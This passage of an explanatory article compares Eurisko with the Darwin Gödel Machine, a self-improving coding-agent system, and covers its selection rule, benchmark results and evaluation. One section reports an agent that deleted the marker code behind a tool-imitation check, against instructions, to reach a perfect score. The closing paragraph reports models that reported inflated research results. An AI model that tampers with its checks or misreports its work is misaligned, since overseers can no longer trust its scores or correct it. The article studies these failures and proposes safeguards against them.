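2. Show o1, an OpenAI model, the agent's code and the record of a task it failed, and ask for one general improvement.
3. Have the agent, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, make that change to its own code.
4. Test the new agent on a few coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

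The archive keeps weak agents as well as strong ones. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*),

where *a* is the share of tasks it solves and *n* is the number of working agents already made from it. An agent that solves half the tasks starts with a weight of 0.5, and one that solves a fifth has a weight of 0.047. After the stronger agent has produced nine working descendants, its weight is down to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely to be chosen. Eurisko's rule H2 deleted unproductive units instead, so it may have lost some that would have paid off later.

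Zhang and colleagues tested the system on SWE-bench, which consists of problems from real Python projects, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. They also ran versions with one feature changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent from the full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
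| Always modify the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always modify the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version in which the first agent made all the changes is the most relevant to recursion. Its agents got better at coding tasks, but the agent that modified them never changed, and the gains soon tapered off. The full system scored higher, which suggests that its modified agents were also better at making modifications. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made all the changes.

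The exact figures are uncertain, partly because Zhang and colleagues picked the best agent by its score on a sample of tasks, which favors agents that scored well by chance. On all of Polyglot, that agent solved 30.7% of tasks, compared with 38.0% on the sample, while the first agent solved 14.2%. They also repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, as far as they reported, and three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The gap between this average and 28.0% is probably too large to be chance.

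Another concern is that o1 saw SWE-bench's official tests for the failed task when it suggested an improvement. But the best agent developed on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, so it had not merely adapted to SWE-bench tasks. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of a SWE-bench sample, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. The agent developed on Polyglot, which had run on OpenAI's o3-mini in the tests, was less adaptable. When Zhang and colleagues switched it to either Claude model, it beat the first agent by little more than a percentage point.

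A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues left open whether a longer run would bring further gains, so the system hasn't passed the test of acceleration either.

| | Eurisko | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Editable parts | Heuristics, types of slot, many Lisp functions and, in principle, the control loop | The agent's Python code, including its instructions, tools and way of working |
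| Fixed parts | A small amount of protected code | The language models, the archive, the selection of agents and the tests |
| Source of changes | Heuristics that make small changes to units | o1 suggests a change, and the agent writes it using Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Evaluator | Simulations for fleets and chips, and records of past results for heuristics | Coding tasks with automatic tests |
| Human role | Lenat entered the concepts and regularly deleted or rewarded rules | People wrote the first agent, the instructions to o1 and the selection rule, and monitored the runs |
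| Measured gain | Two potentially useful heuristics in 9 minutes instead of 34 | SWE-bench score up by 30 points (to 50.0%), full Polyglot score up by 16.5 points (to 30.7%) |

Lenat originally left more of Eurisko's process open to change than Zhang and colleagues did with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues fixed the outer loop, the part that Eurisko never managed to improve, and left changes to it for future work. Niu and colleagues accordingly class the Darwin Gödel Machine as a self-modifying agent that may still rely on a fixed procedure for producing and judging changes. They rank Hyperagents, a later system, one step higher in self-modification because the agent that makes improvements can itself be edited.

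### What the language model knows

The largest difference is the knowledge behind each change. Eurisko replaced EQUAL with EQ because EQ was faster, but it had no information about why Lenat had chosen EQUAL. Its knowledge of programming was limited to what he had entered and what it had derived from that.

One of the most productive changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run was a new file-editing command, which replaces a given piece of text only if it appears exactly once in the file and otherwise reports an error. The agent also wrote five tests for cases such as missing or repeated text. Such precautions are common in the huge amount of human-written code on which Claude was trained. Eurisko removed precautions of this kind when it tried to generalize a function.

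*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* argues that language models greatly reduce the number of possible changes a system has to consider, whereas earlier systems had to search vast spaces of low-level code. The success rates are consistent with this. About half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's new agents still worked, while only 2 of the 298 heuristics in Lenat's first specialization run were potentially useful. The comparison is rough because an agent that works isn't necessarily an improvement, and most of Eurisko's failures were useless rather than harmful.

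This somewhat supports Lenat's later view that a lack of general knowledge held Eurisko back. But the Darwin Gödel Machine also had a better evaluator and far more computing power, so knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

The language model's knowledge also limits the Darwin Gödel Machine, which learns to use the model better but does not change it during a run. Zhang and colleagues therefore see retraining the model as a possible next step.

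People still supplied some advice by hand. The instructions to o1 prohibit loops that run until something stops them, because the agent could get stuck, a problem Lenat also spent much of 1981 on.

### Tampering with the evaluation

The coding tests suit the Darwin Gödel Machine because modifying an agent is itself a coding task, so an agent that scores better should also be better at modifying agents. In Traveller, by contrast, winning battles showed that Eurisko's fleet was good, but not that the program had become better at inventing heuristics.

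However, Liu and colleagues point to results from a later system, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, showing that an agent's current score can be a poor predictor of how well its descendants will perform.

A score can also be wrong because the system has interfered with it. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote text that looked like a command and its output, without running anything. To detect this, they had the agent's code insert special markers whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool.

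The system ran for 150 iterations, and each agent was scored from 0 to 2. One agent reached 1.67 by making real progress on the problem. Another reached 2.0 after two modifications, but it had removed the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still imitate tools, but the check no longer detected when it did.

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents and found that tampering was more common when they did not. But hiding the code was not enough, because the check relied on markers that the agent's own code produced. Eurisko had the same weakness, since its heuristics wrote the credit records that H59 exploited. An evaluator can be safe from tampering only if its evidence is protected as well as its scoring code.

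Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring the use of a component that the system can't modify and that could evaluate and stop the rest of the system. Lenat's solution was similar: he protected some of Eurisko's code from modification.

### AI's part in AI research

AI companies now use agents for a substantial part of their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents failed 75% of the time at writing complex code for running models. Complete research projects are harder still. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of graphics-processor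 time each to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made chance variation look like progress, and both reported inflated results, so people had to check their work. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training did better but still did not fully solve the task.
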